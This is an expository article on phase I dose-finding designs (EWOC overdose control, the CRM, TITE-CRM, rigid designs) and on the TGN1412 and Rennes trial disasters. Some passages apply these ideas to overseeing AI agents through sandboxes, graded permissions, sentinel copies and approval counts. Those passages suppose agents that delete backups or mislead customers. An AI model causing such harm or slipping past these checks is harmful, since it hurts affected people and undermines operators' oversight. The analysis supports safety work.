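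In the 5-fluorouracil example, the second patient always receives 211 mg/m². If the MTDs of many drugs were spread evenly between 140 and 425 mg/m², a quarter of them would be below 211, and a quarter of second patients would receive an overdose. But any one drug has a single MTD, so the second patient never receives an overdose if it is 300 and always does if it is 165. One of the 2017 paper's imaginary drugs has an MTD of 165 and a ρ₀ of 0.25, and its DLT probability at 211 mg/m² is 51%.

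α also says little about the chance that somebody in the trial receives an overdose. Even if the prior is exactly right, that chance is at least 25%, because of the second patient alone. The simplest upper limit comes from adding up the chances for each patient, and it reaches 100% by the fifth patient. For a 40-patient trial, the expected number of overdoses, averaged over the prior, is about ten.

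In Wheeler's simulated trial, the true MTD was 300 mg/m², ρ₀ was 0.08, and α stayed at 0.25 for all 40 patients. The last column below is calculated from the true curve at the doses the patients received.

| Patients | First and last dose (mg/m²) | Doses above 300 | DLTs | DLTs expected at these doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 140 to 328 | 3 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 11–20 | 336 to 290 | 6 | 6 | 3.5 |
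| 21–30 | 279 to 245 | 0 | 6 | 2.3 |
| 31–40 | 237 to 214 | 0 | 5 | 1.8 |

None of the first ten patients had a DLT, so the dose kept rising in smaller and smaller steps: 140, 211, 243, 261, 276, 290, 300, 311, 319 and 328 mg/m². The eleventh patient received 336 mg/m², the highest dose of the trial, and had the first DLT. The dose then fluctuated around 300 mg/m² for a few patients before drifting down.

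Nine of the 40 patients (8 to 14, 16 and 17) received more than the true MTD of 300 mg/m². That is 22.5%, which is close to α = 0.25 only by coincidence. EWOC chooses doses from the patients' results alone, so the same results would have led to the same 40 doses whatever the true MTD was. None of those doses would have been an overdose if the MTD had been 350 mg/m², and 39 would have been if it had been 200. The calculated probability of an overdose was 25% for each of the nine patients whose dose was too high.

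The trial also shows that limiting overdoses doesn't necessarily limit DLTs. Seventeen patients (42.5%) had a DLT, well above the target of one third, and 13 of them were at doses below the MTD. Much of this was bad luck, since the doses given in the second half of the trial would cause about four DLTs on average, but 11 occurred. As a result, the recommended dose had fallen by the end of the trial to 214 mg/m², which has a true DLT probability of only 16%.

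Tighiouart and Rogatko say that how well overdose control protects patients depends on how accurate the posterior is. If the prior is flat and the true MTD is close to the starting dose, the trial will treat many patients before the posterior concentrates near the MTD. An upper limit on the prior, by contrast, slows escalation when there are no DLTs, and the trial can never reach an MTD above that limit.

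The model can also leave out an important factor, as Tighiouart and Rogatko found in a trial of the cancer drug ABR-217620. The model adjusted each patient's dose for the level of certain antibodies in the blood, but not for the type of cancer. Six of the 39 patients (15%) had a DLT, which was below the 20% target. But four of the six were among the 11 patients with kidney cancer, a rate of 36%, compared with two among the other 28 patients. With so few patients, the difference could be due to chance, and when they added cancer type to the model, the 95% interval for its effect included zero. They still concluded that the next trial should set doses by cancer type.

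### Coherence with a fixed bound

A design is coherent if it never raises the dose right after a patient has a DLT and never lowers it right after a patient has none. Tighiouart and Rogatko proved that EWOC is coherent when α is fixed.

The proof assumes that, at any given dose, a DLT is no more likely if the MTD is higher. If a patient has a DLT, the posterior for the MTD shifts towards lower values, because a DLT is more probable when the MTD is low. The probability that the MTD is below any given dose therefore rises or stays the same. The next patient's dose is the one at which this probability equals α, so it falls or stays the same. If the patient has no DLT, the posterior shifts towards higher values, and the next dose rises or stays the same.

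The published proof covers only curves in which the MTD is the single unknown. Wheeler also applies the theorem to the two-number curve. That requires first averaging over ρ₀, whose plausible values depend on the MTD, and the proof doesn't cover this step. In the simulated trial, at least, the dose fell after each of the 17 DLTs and rose after every patient without one.

### Raising the bound during a trial

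Many trials have not kept α fixed. Investigators know least at the beginning, when a low α protects patients from a dose far above the MTD. As the data accumulate, a very large overdose becomes less likely, and a low α mostly holds the dose down. A trial of the cancer drug R115777, which Tighiouart and Rogatko describe, began with α at 0.3 and raised it in small steps to 0.5. (After 33 patients, the 95% interval for the MTD still ran from 160.5 to 536.1 mg/m², within an allowed range of 60 to 600.)

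Fixing α at 0.25 also has a practical drawback. Patients always receive less than the median estimate of the MTD, so that estimate can be much higher at the end of the trial than any dose a patient has received.

But if α rises on a fixed schedule, it can rise right after a DLT, and then the theorem no longer applies. Wheeler proved that this can make the dose go up. Before the DLT, the probability that the current dose x was an overdose was α. The DLT raises that probability to a higher value, α′. If the bound stays at α, the next dose is lower. If the bound rises to exactly α′, the next patient receives the same dose. If it rises further, the next dose is higher, unless the posterior has already ruled out every MTD above x.

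How big a rise this takes depends on how much a single DLT moves the posterior, which lessens as data accumulate. For each patient in the simulated trial, Wheeler calculated the lowest bound that would have raised the next dose if that patient had had a DLT. It was 0.50 after the second patient, 0.35 after the tenth, 0.32 after the twentieth and 0.29 after the fortieth. From patient 24 onwards, a rise from 0.25 to 0.30 was sometimes enough. Real trials have used steps of 0.04 and 0.05.

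Wheeler then simulated 100 trials for each of six set-ups. With the original set-up, the bound needed at patient 40 averaged 0.32, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.36. With a strong prior, equivalent to about ten patients' data, the average was already 0.30 at patient 10, because new results changed the posterior little. When there were only six possible doses, the average stayed around 0.40 for most of the trial, since the bound had to rise enough to reach the next dose, but any wrong change in dose was then at least 57 mg/m².

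The remedy is to raise α only after a patient without a DLT. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander propose a formula for this:

α for the next patient = α_min + (0.50 − α_min) × (number of patients without a DLT) / S

α rises with each patient after the first who has no DLT, reaches 0.50 after S such patients, and goes no higher. For 40 patients and θ = 1/3, S was set to 12⅔ so that α reaches 0.50 about halfway through the trial if DLTs occur at the target rate. If α starts at 0.25, each patient without a DLT adds about 0.02. A DLT leaves α unchanged, so the theorem for a fixed bound covers that step. If the first ten patients have no DLTs, as in Wheeler's trial, α is 0.43 for the eleventh. A schedule that rises in equal steps to 0.50 at the same halfway point would have reached only 0.37.

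They compared this rule with fixed and scheduled bounds by simulating 1,000 trials of 40 patients for each of ten imaginary drugs. Incoherent increases were rare. The worst schedule, which had been used in practice, raised α by 0.05 for five patients in a row and produced between 5 and 21 incoherent increases per 1,000 trials, depending on the drug. Across the scheduled designs, these increases averaged 3.5 mg/m² and never exceeded 11 mg/m². With six fixed doses, there was at most about one incoherent increase per 1,000 trials, but it was a jump of 50 mg/m². The numbers are probably low because the schedules raise α fairly early, when a single DLT still moves the posterior a lot, and stop at 0.50.

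The problem is real but small, and the best argument for the remedy is that it found the MTD about as accurately as the scheduled bounds did. Keeping α at 0.25 also guarantees coherence and led to the fewest DLTs, but with six fixed doses it gave the fewest patients the MTD for eight of the ten drugs. Its final estimates tended to be too high if the statisticians used the median of the posterior, and too low if they used the next dose the trial would have given.

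### Fixed dose lists and newer variants

EWOC can recommend any dose in a range, but most trials use a short list of doses, so investigators have to round the recommendation. If the 5-fluorouracil trial had allowed only multiples of 50, rounding to the nearest dose would have raised the third patient's dose from 243 mg/m² to 250, and the probability of an overdose would have been slightly more than 25%. Rounding down to 200 would have kept that probability below 25% but slowed escalation. Diniz and colleagues simulated rounding to the nearest dose with lists of 5, 6, 11 and 21 doses. On average, these trials caused no more DLTs than trials that could use any dose. But the shorter the list, the more often a trial's DLT rate ended up more than ten percentage points from the target. Trials with the five-dose list were especially bad at finding the MTD when none of the five doses was close to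 it.

Few trials have used the original design. Wheeler and colleagues cite a review of 1,235 cancer trials published between 1991 and 2006, of which three used EWOC. *Acute High Dose Melatonin for Encephalopathy of the Newborn (ACUMEN) Study* (Pang, Macneil and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent plan to use it, in a first-in-human trial of intravenous melatonin for babies whose brains were short of oxygen around birth. An independent board will also review safety data and drug levels in the blood before recommending any dose increase.

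Other trials use only the limit. In *A phase Ib trial of combined PKC and MEK inhibition*, which tested two drugs for melanoma of the eye, the statisticians estimated the DLT rate for each combination of doses. They ruled out any combination with at least a 25% chance of a true DLT rate above 35%. They then recommended the remaining combination most likely to have a rate between 16% and 35%. *A phase 1 study of PF-07260437*, on a drug for breast, ovarian and endometrial cancer, also required the risk of overdosing to be below 25%. The 25% limit can mean different things in different trials because they define an overdose differently. A dose with a true DLT rate of 34% was on target in the melanoma trial but would have been an overdose in the 5-fluorouracil trial.

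Some variants keep the limit and use more detailed data. *Pharmacokinetic Measurements in Dose Finding Model Guided by Escalation with Overdose Control* (2024) adds measurements of how patients' bodies process the drug. *Dose Finding in Oncology Trials Guided by Ordinal Toxicity Grades* uses side effects that are too mild to count as DLTs. If a patient has a moderate one, the next dose is lower than it would have been after a mild one or none.

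*Dose-finding design based on level set estimation* (Seno, Matsui and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed limit with a preference for lower doses. The design sorts doses into those with a DLT rate above θ and those at or below it, using a flexible curve instead of the straight line. Let p be the posterior probability that a dose is not an overdose. Testing the dose with the most uncertain classification, which has the highest value of min(p, 1−p), would be the quickest way to learn. To protect patients, the design multiplies this value by pʳ. For example, two doses with p of 0.6 and 0.4 both score 0.4 without the extra factor. With r = 1, they score 0.24 and 0.16, so the next cohort receives the safer one.

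This is a weaker restraint than EWOC with α = 0.25. If any dose were possible, setting r = 1 would select the one with a 50% probability of being an overdose, and lowering that to 25% would require r = 3. The design rules out a dose outright only when the probability of an overdose is above 90%, with a stricter rule when even the lowest dose looks too toxic. In the paper's example trial, the last six cohorts all received the fourth of five doses. By the end, the probability that this dose was an overdose was 32%. A 25% limit would have kept patients on the third dose, for which the probability was 1%.

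Seno and colleagues simulated 2,000 trials for each of 20 imaginary drugs. In four cases the MTD was the highest dose, so no overdose was possible. In 12 of the other 16, the new design with r = 1 gave overdoses to the smallest share of patients. The CRM consistently gave them to the largest share, by up to ten percentage points. The comparison also included BOIN and an earlier design based on a similar flexible curve. It did not include EWOC, so it is unclear whether the new design would overdose fewer patients than a design with a fixed 25% limit.

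## Where to start, how fast to go, and harm that appears late

EWOC cannot base a trial's first dose on patients' results, because there are none yet. In the 5-fluorouracil example, the first patient received the lowest dose allowed. If the lowest dose is dangerous, a rule for choosing the next dose cannot protect the first patient or anyone else who receives the drug before the harm appears.

Investigators guard against this with simpler measures. They start with a low dose, treat one person before the rest, limit each increase, and decide in advance what will make them stop. Two trials in healthy volunteers, in London in 2006 and in Rennes in 2016, went badly wrong when some of these measures were missing or too weak.

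### Choosing the first dose

Toxicologists usually begin with the highest dose that does no harm in animals, the no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL). They convert it to a human dose and divide the result by a safety factor. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), they should compare how much drug reaches the body in animals and humans, not just the doses. The safety factor should reflect how new the drug is, whether its effects are lasting or irreversible, and how well the animals represent humans.

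Another method starts from the smallest dose likely to have any effect in humans, the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL). Researchers estimate it partly from laboratory tests on human cells, for example by measuring how much of the drug's target is occupied at each concentration. Healthy volunteers should normally start below the dose at which the drug becomes active. For patients with a serious disease, a dose that low may not be appropriate.

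A safety factor helps if humans are more sensitive than animals to the same harm, but not if the animals cannot suffer that harm at all. *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of methods for converting doses between species, gives the example of fialuridine, an antiviral drug. In a 1993 trial, it destroyed patients' livers. Five people died and two needed transplants. Tests in several species had shown no sign of this, because the drug does its damage through a transporter found only in human mitochondria.

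### London, 2006

TGN1412 was an antibody that stimulated T cells, a type of immune cell, through a receptor called CD28. Its developer, TeGenero, hired the research company Parexel to run the first trial in humans. The starting dose was one five-hundredth of the NOAEL in monkeys. Six volunteers received the drug and two received a placebo.

According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the first infusion of the drug began at 08:00 on 13 March and the sixth at 09:00. Symptoms appeared one to two hours after infusion, so staff learned almost nothing from one volunteer before treating the next. By midnight all six needed intensive care. A two-hour wait after the first infusion would probably have spared the other five.

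The developers had foreseen this kind of reaction, in which immune cells release large amounts of signalling molecules called cytokines. An immunologist, writing on TeGenero's notepaper, told the ethics committee that the risk was low but not zero. The plan was to treat eight people within two hours, and neither the committee nor the medical assessor at the UK regulator, the MHRA, questioned the intervals. According to the volunteers' information sheet, staff would stagger the infusions "for practical reasons".

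The MHRA's inquiry blamed the accident on the drug, not the trial's design. In the BMJ's *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design*, Joe Collier, a professor of medicines policy, objected that treating volunteers one at a time could have reduced the number seriously harmed. These explanations are compatible, because the drug's unexpected action explains why the first volunteer fell ill and the lack of spacing between doses explains why five more did.

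The monkeys' NOAEL was also a poor guide to the human starting dose, even after division by 500, because monkeys and humans differ in which of their T cells carry CD28. *Beyond Body Weight* attributes the accident to this difference. The monkeys had released low levels of cytokines, and *TGN1412*, a review of the case, concludes that this warning sign should have prompted more caution. It also concludes that the developers had done too few tests on human cells.

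CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that a government-appointed expert group led by Gordon Duff made a recommendation for trials of higher-risk drugs: researchers should give the first dose to one person, then wait long enough for any reaction to develop. This is called sentinel dosing. The Royal Statistical Society's working party also wanted every protocol to justify the interval between volunteers. The European Medicines Agency issued its first guideline on such trials in 2007.

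### Rennes, 2016

BIA 10-2474 blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. The Portuguese company Bial developed the drug, mainly to treat pain, and Biotrial ran the trial in Rennes.

The first part of the trial, in which each volunteer took a single dose, had protections that the London trial lacked. In each cohort, one volunteer on the drug and one on placebo received their dose before the other six. The starting dose was 0.25 mg, about 1/400 of the human equivalent of the animal NOAEL. *Rapport du Comité Scientifique Spécialisé Temporaire (CSST) « Inhibiteurs de la FAAH »* (2016), written for the French medicines agency, ANSM, describes this dose as cautious. But 0.25 mg turned out to block about half of the enzyme in humans, so it was already an active dose. Single doses eventually reached 100 mg without serious harm.

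In the second part, volunteers took the drug every day for ten days, and everyone in a cohort took it at the same hour. Successive cohorts received 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 mg a day. The next cohort began taking 50 mg on 6 January 2016. On the evening of 10 January, after the fifth dose, one volunteer went to hospital. At eight the next morning, staff gave the other five their sixth dose without waiting for the results of his brain scan and other tests, and then stopped the trial.

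The first volunteer was brain-dead three days after his symptoms began. The other five also went to hospital over the following days. One of them had no symptoms, but two still had problems with memory and coordination when they were discharged.

Between cohorts, the investigators had collected evidence that could have changed the plan. Animal results had suggested that blocking FAAH completely in humans would take 10 to 40 mg, but 5 mg was nearly enough. A dose of 50 mg was therefore about ten times the dose needed to block FAAH, and the excess could act only on other targets. The planned maximum of 100 mg came from animal results, and the investigators never revised it.

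The step from 20 to 50 mg was also two and a half times the previous dose, whereas earlier steps in this part had doubled it. From about 20 mg a day, the amount of drug in the body rose faster than the dose, so the step was larger than it looked. The investigators could not have seen this, because the protocol required blood-level results only from two cohorts earlier, and the latest they had were for 10 mg. The ANSM committee found the accelerated dose increase hard to understand and thought it had probably played an important part in the accident.

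Bial replied that there had been no warning signs up to 20 mg. Six people had taken 20 mg for ten days without serious harm, but that is weak evidence that even 20 mg was safe. If the drug seriously harmed 39% of people at that dose, all six would escape serious harm about 5% of the time. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, David Webb, president of the British Pharmacological Society, told Nature's website that raising the dose without consulting the enzyme measurements was "flying blind".

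It is less clear whether the animal tests should have prevented the trial. The ANSM committee found nothing in them that ruled out testing in humans, though animals had tolerated this drug less well than similar drugs. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, a later review, cites weakness and poor coordination in animals even below toxic doses. US and European regulators eventually concluded that the drug had acted on something other than FAAH, according to *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*. Hundreds of people have taken other FAAH blockers without similar harm.

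France's social affairs inspectorate, IGAS (2016), noted in a separate inquiry that Bial had expected little risk and seen no need for special precautions. IGAS criticised Biotrial mainly for its conduct in the hours after the first volunteer fell ill. Biotrial had not kept itself properly informed of his condition, and it gave the other volunteers another dose without formally telling them what had happened (NDTV, *Major shortcomings in French drug trial death lab*). The authorities heard about the accident only on 14 January (Outsourcing-Pharma, *Biotrial criticised over fatal Phase I study by France's social affairs inspectorate*, 2016).

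### What the 2017 guideline changed

The European Medicines Agency revised its guideline after Rennes, partly to cover trials that combine several parts under one protocol. The new version took effect in February 2018.

| | Rennes protocol | 2017 guideline |
|---|---|---|
| One person first | Single-dose cohorts only | Expected in every cohort, for single and repeated doses |
| Results needed before an increase | No adverse effects in the previous cohort, and blood levels from two cohorts earlier | Safety results from the previous cohort, blood levels and drug effects as appropriate, and a review of all earlier cohorts |
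| Upper limit | 100 mg, based on animal results | A maximum exposure that takes account of when the target is fully blocked |
| When to stop | Severe reactions in four of eight volunteers | One serious reaction, or severe reactions in two volunteers in a cohort |

("Severe" describes how intense a reaction is. A serious reaction is one that threatens life or puts someone in hospital, for example.)

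Protocols must also state the largest increase allowed from one cohort to the next. The increases should be smaller if the drug's effects rise steeply with dose, or if the amount in the body rises faster than the dose. Looking for an MTD in healthy volunteers is inappropriate under the guideline, so the 3+3, CRM and EWOC designs belong mainly in trials with patients.

The new stopping rule counts a reaction only if it is at least possibly related to the drug, so it would have halted dosing at Rennes after the first volunteer went to hospital only if the investigators had accepted that the drug might be responsible. The ANSM committee inferred from the doses given the next morning that Biotrial had not thought a link possible, a kind of misjudgement that a stricter threshold cannot correct.

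Sentinel dosing has a similar weakness. In London, a wait of two hours would probably have been enough. At Rennes, the harm appeared only after five daily doses, so a volunteer who started one day early would still have seemed well when the others took their first dose. Under the guideline, the people planning the trial choose how long to wait, and they have to guess how long harm will take to appear.

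### Deciding before the results are in

Many cancer trials watch each patient for 28 days before recording whether they had a DLT. For some treatments, including immunotherapy, that is too short. A longer period catches more of the harm but can also delay the trial, as *Statistical Frameworks for Time-to-Event Dose-Finding Designs* (Zhou and Ji, 2020) describes. Designs such as 3+3, BOIN and the original CRM need complete results, so the trial has to stop enrolling while it waits for them. Patients who arrive in the meantime may have no other treatment left, and the trial costs several thousand dollars a day to keep open.

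Investigators could instead treat new patients and ignore the results of those still under observation, but this overestimates the drug's toxicity, because a DLT is counted as soon as it occurs, while a patient without one is counted only when the observation period ends. Counting every patient who has not yet had a DLT as safe underestimates the toxicity.

The time-to-event continual reassessment method (TITE-CRM), which Cheung and Chappell introduced in 2000, gives unfinished patients partial weight. Suppose the DLT probability at a dose is p, and a patient has completed a fraction w of the observation period without a DLT. For a patient who had completed the whole period, the CRM would multiply the likelihood by 1 − p. TITE-CRM multiplies it by

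1 − w × p

This is the probability of getting that far without a DLT, if DLTs are equally likely at any point in the period. A patient who has a DLT counts in full immediately. The rest of the method works like the CRM.

Suppose three patients start a treatment together, the observation period is 12 months, and none has a DLT. The table shows the posterior probability that the true DLT rate is above 0.35, with a uniform prior and no results from other doses.

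| Months observed | Weight of each patient | Probability that the DLT rate is above 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 65% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 55% |
| 6 | 0.50 | 43% |
| 9 | 0.75 | 29% |
| 12 | 1 | 18% |

If the investigators counted all three patients as safe after three months, they would put the probability at 18% instead of 55%.

The weights are only as reliable as the assumption about when DLTs occur. If every DLT happened in the last three months of the year, nine months without one would be no evidence of safety, yet the formula would still reduce the probability from 65% to 29%. Statisticians can use weights that grow slowly at first, but they need to know roughly when the harm appears, and early trials are often the first chance to find out.

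*Magnetic resonance guided adaptive stereotactic body radiotherapy for lung tumors* (Regnery, Ristau and colleagues, 2022) sets out the protocol for MAGELLAN, a German trial that combines TITE-CRM with several of the simpler protections. The trial tests radiotherapy for lung tumours very close to the main airways or the oesophagus. In an earlier trial, 15% of patients who received eight sessions of 7 gray (Gy, the unit of radiation dose) near the airways died from the treatment. Some complications take months to develop, so MAGELLAN counts DLTs over 12 months.

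The starting dose is based on the hospital's own patient records, which suggested that ten sessions of 5 Gy were safe. The first patients therefore receive ten sessions of 5.5 Gy. The dose can then rise to 6 and 6.5 Gy per session, in steps of less than 10%.

All three patients in the first cohort must complete 12 months before the dose can rise. After that, the investigators can update the model once the patients in the current cohort have a combined 18 months of observation, with at least three months each. Complete results would require 36 months. The model recommends the dose most likely to have a DLT rate between 0.25 and 0.35. It cannot skip a level on the way up or choose a dose with more than a 33.3% posterior probability of a DLT rate above 0.35. The 33.3% limit is a feasibility bound like EWOC's, but looser than the usual 25%.

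While a cohort is under observation, up to six more patients can receive the dose one level below the current recommendation. Enrolment ends after 40 months or 36 patients (38 if the last cohort is incomplete). It can end sooner, for instance if the model recommends the same dose four times in a row. If each cohort of three had to complete its 12 months before the next one started, at most four cohorts, or 12 patients, could start treatment within 40 months.

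When observation is incomplete, the weights leave more of the posterior probability at high DLT rates, which makes the bound harder to satisfy. In the example above, three patients with six months each without a DLT would leave a 43% probability that the rate is above 0.35, so a limit of 33.3% would rule the dose out. MAGELLAN's model also uses results from other doses, so its figures would differ. But if complications tend to come late in the year, the weights will understate the risk and the bound will allow doses that it should rule out.

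### Sandboxes, copies and late harm from agents

These protections have rough counterparts for AI agents, though the case for them rests on analogy, not trial results. Before an agent does real work, its operator can test it in a sandbox, a copy of the computer system where its actions have no outside effects. Like animal tests of a drug, sandbox tests can miss harms that appear only in real use. For example, a sandbox with no real customers cannot show that an agent's emails mislead customers, however many it sends.

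An operator using the NOAEL approach would start the agent at the highest permission level that did no damage in the sandbox. An operator using the MABEL approach would start it below the level at which its actions first affect anyone, for example by letting it draft emails but not send them. The MABEL approach is safer when the operator doubts that the sandbox resembles the real system.

Operators often run many copies of the same agent. The copies share the same faults, so a situation that makes one fail may make them all fail, much as TGN1412 harmed all six volunteers. Giving a new permission to one copy first limits the damage, provided the operator waits long enough for harm to appear before extending it to the others. Stopping software is also easier than reversing a dose, since one command can pause every copy. But someone has to give that command while it is still unclear whether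 the agent caused the problem, and Biotrial failed to stop dosing when it faced the same uncertainty about its drug.

Some harm takes much longer to discover. If an agent deletes the wrong backup, nobody may notice until someone needs it. Under Taneja and Weber's rule, an agent needs 59 clean approvals in a row before it can act unattended, if the tolerable failure rate is 5%. Suppose failures come to light evenly over a month, and the operator checks each action after about a week, a quarter of that time. An action with a 5% chance of failure then has only a 1.25% chance of a failure that the operator can see by then. By the same calculation, the agent would need 239 clean approvals instead of 59.

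Agents also act much faster than trials enrol patients. If an agent makes 1,000 changes a day and each could take 30 days to reveal a fault, the outcomes of about 30,000 changes are unknown at any time. Its operator could adapt MAGELLAN's solution by letting the agent keep working one permission level down while results from the higher level come in.

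## When the assumed link between dose and harm is wrong

Keeping an agent one permission level down while results come in is cautious only if the lower level is less risky. Trials make the same assumption, that harm rises with the dose, whenever they use results at one dose to judge another.

Assuming only that the DLT rate never falls as the dose rises can leave a fairly wide range of possible rates at untested doses. Suppose a very large trial found DLT rates of 10% at the second dose and 40% at the fifth. The rates at the third and fourth doses must lie between 10% and 40%, but the rate at the sixth could be anything from 40% to 100%. In *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage*, Manski (2023) works with such ranges and argues that assuming a specific curve adds information only if the curve is correct.

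Model-based designs such as the CRM and EWOC assume a curve linking dose to harm because they have to choose the next dose from the results of a few dozen patients. Sweeting, Mander and Sabin (2013), in *bcrm Bayesian Continual Reassessment Method Designs for Phase I Dose Finding Trials*, point out that knowledge about untested doses then comes mostly from the prior.

### Initial guesses that outweigh the results

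The best-known failure comes from a real cancer trial that Neuenschwander, Branson and Gsponer (2008) used in *Critical aspects of the Bayesian approach to phase I cancer trials* to compare the CRM with their own approach. *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* (Oron and Hoff, 2012) describes the trial, which had 15 doses and a target DLT rate of 30%. None of the 16 patients who received the four lowest doses had a DLT, and the CRM then recommended the twelfth dose. The investigators went only to the seventh, which was two and a half times the fourth, and both patients who received it had DLTs. The CRM still recommended raising the dose, to the ninth.

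Brock (2023), in *Two-parameter logistic model for dose-finding by Neuenschwander, Branson & Gsponer*, recalculated the model's estimates with one fewer patient at the third dose. The table shows these estimates beside those from a second set of initial guesses, which Brock spaced further apart.

| Dose | Original guess | Estimate after the two DLTs | Brock's guess | Estimate after the two DLTs |
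|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| 9 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The curve had one adjustable number, so all the estimates rose or fell together. The original guesses for the seven lowest doses were all between 1% and 5%, so good results at the lowest doses also kept the estimate for the seventh dose low. The model put the DLT rate at that dose at 17%. If that were right, two DLTs in two patients would happen only 3% of the time.

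The CRM is normally coherent, but Oron and Hoff explain that the proof covers only trials in which patients are receiving the dose the model recommends. Here they were receiving a dose five levels lower. The two DLTs lowered the recommendation from the twelfth dose to the ninth, but that was still an increase for the next patients. An overdose limit of 25% would have prevented the increase, because under the model the ninth dose had a more than 50% chance of having a DLT rate above 30%.

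The investigators paused the trial. Neuenschwander and colleagues replaced the curve with one that had two adjustable numbers, and they made the decision rule penalise toxicity more heavily. The new design recommended the sixth dose, where two of nine patients had DLTs, and that dose became the MTD.

Brock defends the CRM, calling the case "a didactic example for how not to choose a skeleton". With the wider-spaced guesses, the original one-number curve also recommends the sixth dose. The two-number curve without the heavier penalty recommends staying at the seventh. So the error probably came more from the guesses than from the kind of curve. But investigators have to make those guesses before they treat anyone, and here the guesses determined whether the dose went up or down after two DLTs in two patients.

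O'Quigley and Conaway offer a more general defence, which is that the curve only has to be roughly right near the MTD. They cite a proof that a CRM trial eventually settles on the MTD if the curve, once adjusted to match the true DLT rate at a single dose, gives the true MTD whichever dose is chosen.

In the earlier example, the true rates are 0.03, 0.08, 0.16, 0.28 and 0.45, and the target is 0.30. If the model raises every initial guess to the same power, guesses of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 satisfy the condition, even though no single power reproduces all five true rates. With guesses of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, the condition fails. Matching the curve to the true 3% at the lowest dose then gives an estimate of 14% for the fifth dose, so that dose looks like the MTD although its true rate is 45%.

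In simulations that O'Quigley and Conaway cite, the CRM found the MTD almost as often as an imaginary trial in which investigators know exactly what dose each patient can tolerate. They also object to adding a second parameter to the dose-toxicity curve, because once a trial has settled on one dose, its results can determine only the DLT rate at that dose, and infinitely many two-parameter curves match that rate.

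Oron and Hoff are less reassured, because in an earlier study with randomly generated drugs, most of the true curves failed the condition for settling on the MTD itself. A weaker guarantee, which Cheung (2010) calls an indifference interval in *Stochastic Approximation and Modern Model-Based Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, is that the trial eventually stays at doses whose DLT rates are within a chosen margin of the target. But Cheung warns that this guarantee applies to very large trials and does not ensure good results in small ones.

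In small trials, the prior can matter as much as the choice of design. Oron and Hoff simulated CRM trials of 32 patients with identical initial guesses but three different priors. When the MTD was the highest of six doses, the trials found it 41%, 29% or 7% of the time, depending on the prior. The prior that gave 7% favoured low doses and did best when the MTD was one of the three lowest.

An operator who uses past results to decide what an agent may do next must also choose initial guesses about how safe each action is. If the operator rates reading files and changing a live database as almost equally safe, a long record of reading files without failures will make database changes look safe too. Spacing the guesses further apart would help, as it did in Brock's recalculation. So would a separate rule that a failure never leads to more permission, regardless of the model's output.

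### Trials that get stuck

A design can avoid relying on a wrong dose-toxicity curve by not using one, but then it may never recover from an unlucky result. Cheung gives an example in which patients enter in pairs and the target DLT rate is 20%. The design always chooses the dose with the estimated rate closest to the target, as the CRM does, but it estimates the rates by isotonic regression instead of fitting a curve. BOIN trials use the same method for their final estimates.

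The first pair of patients receives the lowest dose, and neither has a DLT. The second pair receives the second dose, and one of the two has a DLT. The estimate for the second dose is now 50%, so the next pair returns to the lowest dose. The estimate for the second dose stays at 50% however many patients do well on the lowest dose, so the trial never tries the second dose again. If the second dose is the MTD, with a true DLT rate of 20%, the probability that at least one of the first two patients to receive it has a DLT is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. In at least 36% of such trials, patients stay on too low a dose however long the trial lasts. Cheung calls this property rigidity.

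The ordinary CRM avoids this rigidity because its curve links the doses, so good results at one dose lower the estimated risk at the next. Suppose the initial guesses for the two lowest doses were 10% and 20%, and the trial used the same power curve as before without a prior. Two more patients without DLTs at the lowest dose would then be enough to return the trial to the second dose. BOIN also avoids this problem, because it raises the dose whenever the DLT rate at the current dose is low enough, unless its safety rule has eliminated the next dose.

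A continual reassessment method (CRM) trial can give most of its patients the wrong dose. When Oron and Hoff simulated trials of 16 pairs of patients, about half the trials had given five pairs in a row the same dose by the eighth pair, and 80 to 90% had done so by the twelfth. Settling early did not mean the dose was right. In one set of trials, an average of about 8.5 of the last 15 pairs received the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), but in 14% of trials two pairs or fewer did. In another set, the starting dose was the MTD, and a fifth of the trials left it immediately and never returned.

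Much of this depended on the order in which patients arrived. Oron and Hoff gave every simulated trial the same 32 patients in a different random order, and the results varied almost as widely. Early patients have a large influence because a design that always gives the dose that looks best collects little evidence about other doses. Oron and Hoff prefer a simple up-and-down rule, which raises the dose if neither patient in a pair has a DLT and lowers it otherwise. This rule found the MTD about as often as the CRM did, and the number of patients who received the MTD varied much less between trials. But the rule keeps moving between doses by design, so usually no more than about half the pairs can receive the MTD.

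An agent could get stuck in the same way if its operator withdrew a permission after one early failure and no amount of good work at the lower level could restore it. Unlike a trial's investigators, the operator can gather evidence about the higher level without granting it, because the agent can still propose higher-level actions and an overseer can approve or refuse each one.

### Combinations with no single order of risk

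*Applying the Partial Order Continual Reassessment Method to High‐Dimensional Treatment Combinations* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 465 early cancer trials sponsored by the US National Cancer Institute, 69% of which tested drug combinations. Data on each drug alone may not be enough to judge whether a combination is safe, according to *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents*. The safest and most effective doses in a combination are rarely the same as those for each drug alone.

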